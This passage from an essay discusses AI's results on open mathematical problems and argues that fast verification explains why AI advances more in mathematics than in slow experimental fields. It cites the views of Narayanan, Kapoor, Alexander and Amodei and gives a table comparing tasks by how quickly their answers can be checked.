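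The choice of problems makes neglect a less likely explanation. Mathematicians know these problems well, and many have tried to solve the most famous ones, so neglect can't account for all of them. But papers often mention a problem only because another result depends on it, so the number of mentions doesn't show how many people were seriously working on it.

Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. These figures don't support the idea that AI did well by searching huge numbers of cases for counterexamples, which takes more patience than insight. But a proof can also come from combining known methods in a way nobody had tried, as in the Erdős theorem that an AI proved with an existing branch of mathematics. To measure the depth of the proofs, specialists would have to read them and judge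 how many contain ideas new to them, and how long people would have needed to find those ideas.

The pace may also slow, since the remaining open problems could be harder. Even if it does, people were evidently nowhere near the limit in mathematics. Narayanan and Kapoor could count mathematics as an exception, as they do chess, but it is a large one because so much of science and engineering depends on it.

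### Checking, chance and new data

Proofs are quick to check, which helps explain why AI has advanced further in mathematics than in most other research. Suppose each of an AI's attempts at a problem has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, so it needs 1,000 attempts on average. If a computer can check each attempt in a second, checking them all takes about 17 minutes. If each attempt requires a three-month experiment and the experiments must run one after another, it takes 250 years. A smarter AI with a 1 in 10 chance would save about 17 minutes in the first case and more than 247 years in the second.

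Intelligence is no less valuable when results are slow to check, because good judgment then matters more. But that judgment is also harder to acquire, because an AI that waits months for each result gets little practice. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between what AI can do when success is easy to verify and what it can do on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. If that gap lasts, AI's record in mathematics is a poor guide to other fields. But the gap could close as AI improves, and they plan to repeat the test with newer models.

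Chance limits how well anyone can forecast, however practiced, but the limit depends more on the question than on the subject. The result of a match between two equal teams is nearly random, while the US will almost certainly not bomb Canada next month. Alexander suggests that some questions that seem unanswerable, such as whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050, may involve very little chance. Someone who understood both AI and economics well enough could perhaps answer the question about jobs.

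| Task | How soon someone can check an answer | Main limit on a smarter mind |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | Often within minutes, by computer | Difficulty of the problem |
| Forecasting an election | On election day | Chance |
| Choosing between theories in particle physics | After the next large experiment | Missing data |
| Developing a drug | After months or years of trials | Slow experiments and regulation |

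The limits in the last column can change. Amodei expects them to hold AI back heavily at first, but he expects AI to then find ways around many of them, for example by designing a bigger particle accelerator or by replacing some animal experiments with work on cells. Kapoor and colleagues criticize Amodei, but they also treat slow drug trials as a problem to work on, and ask what prevents researchers from doing more of the testing in computer simulations.

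People can still disagree about how much of the waiting in medical research is avoidable. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two would have been enough. Aging is a harder case because it takes decades to observe. He thinks AI could help double the human lifespan within 5 to 10 years, but he admits that we may not know by then whether it has worked.
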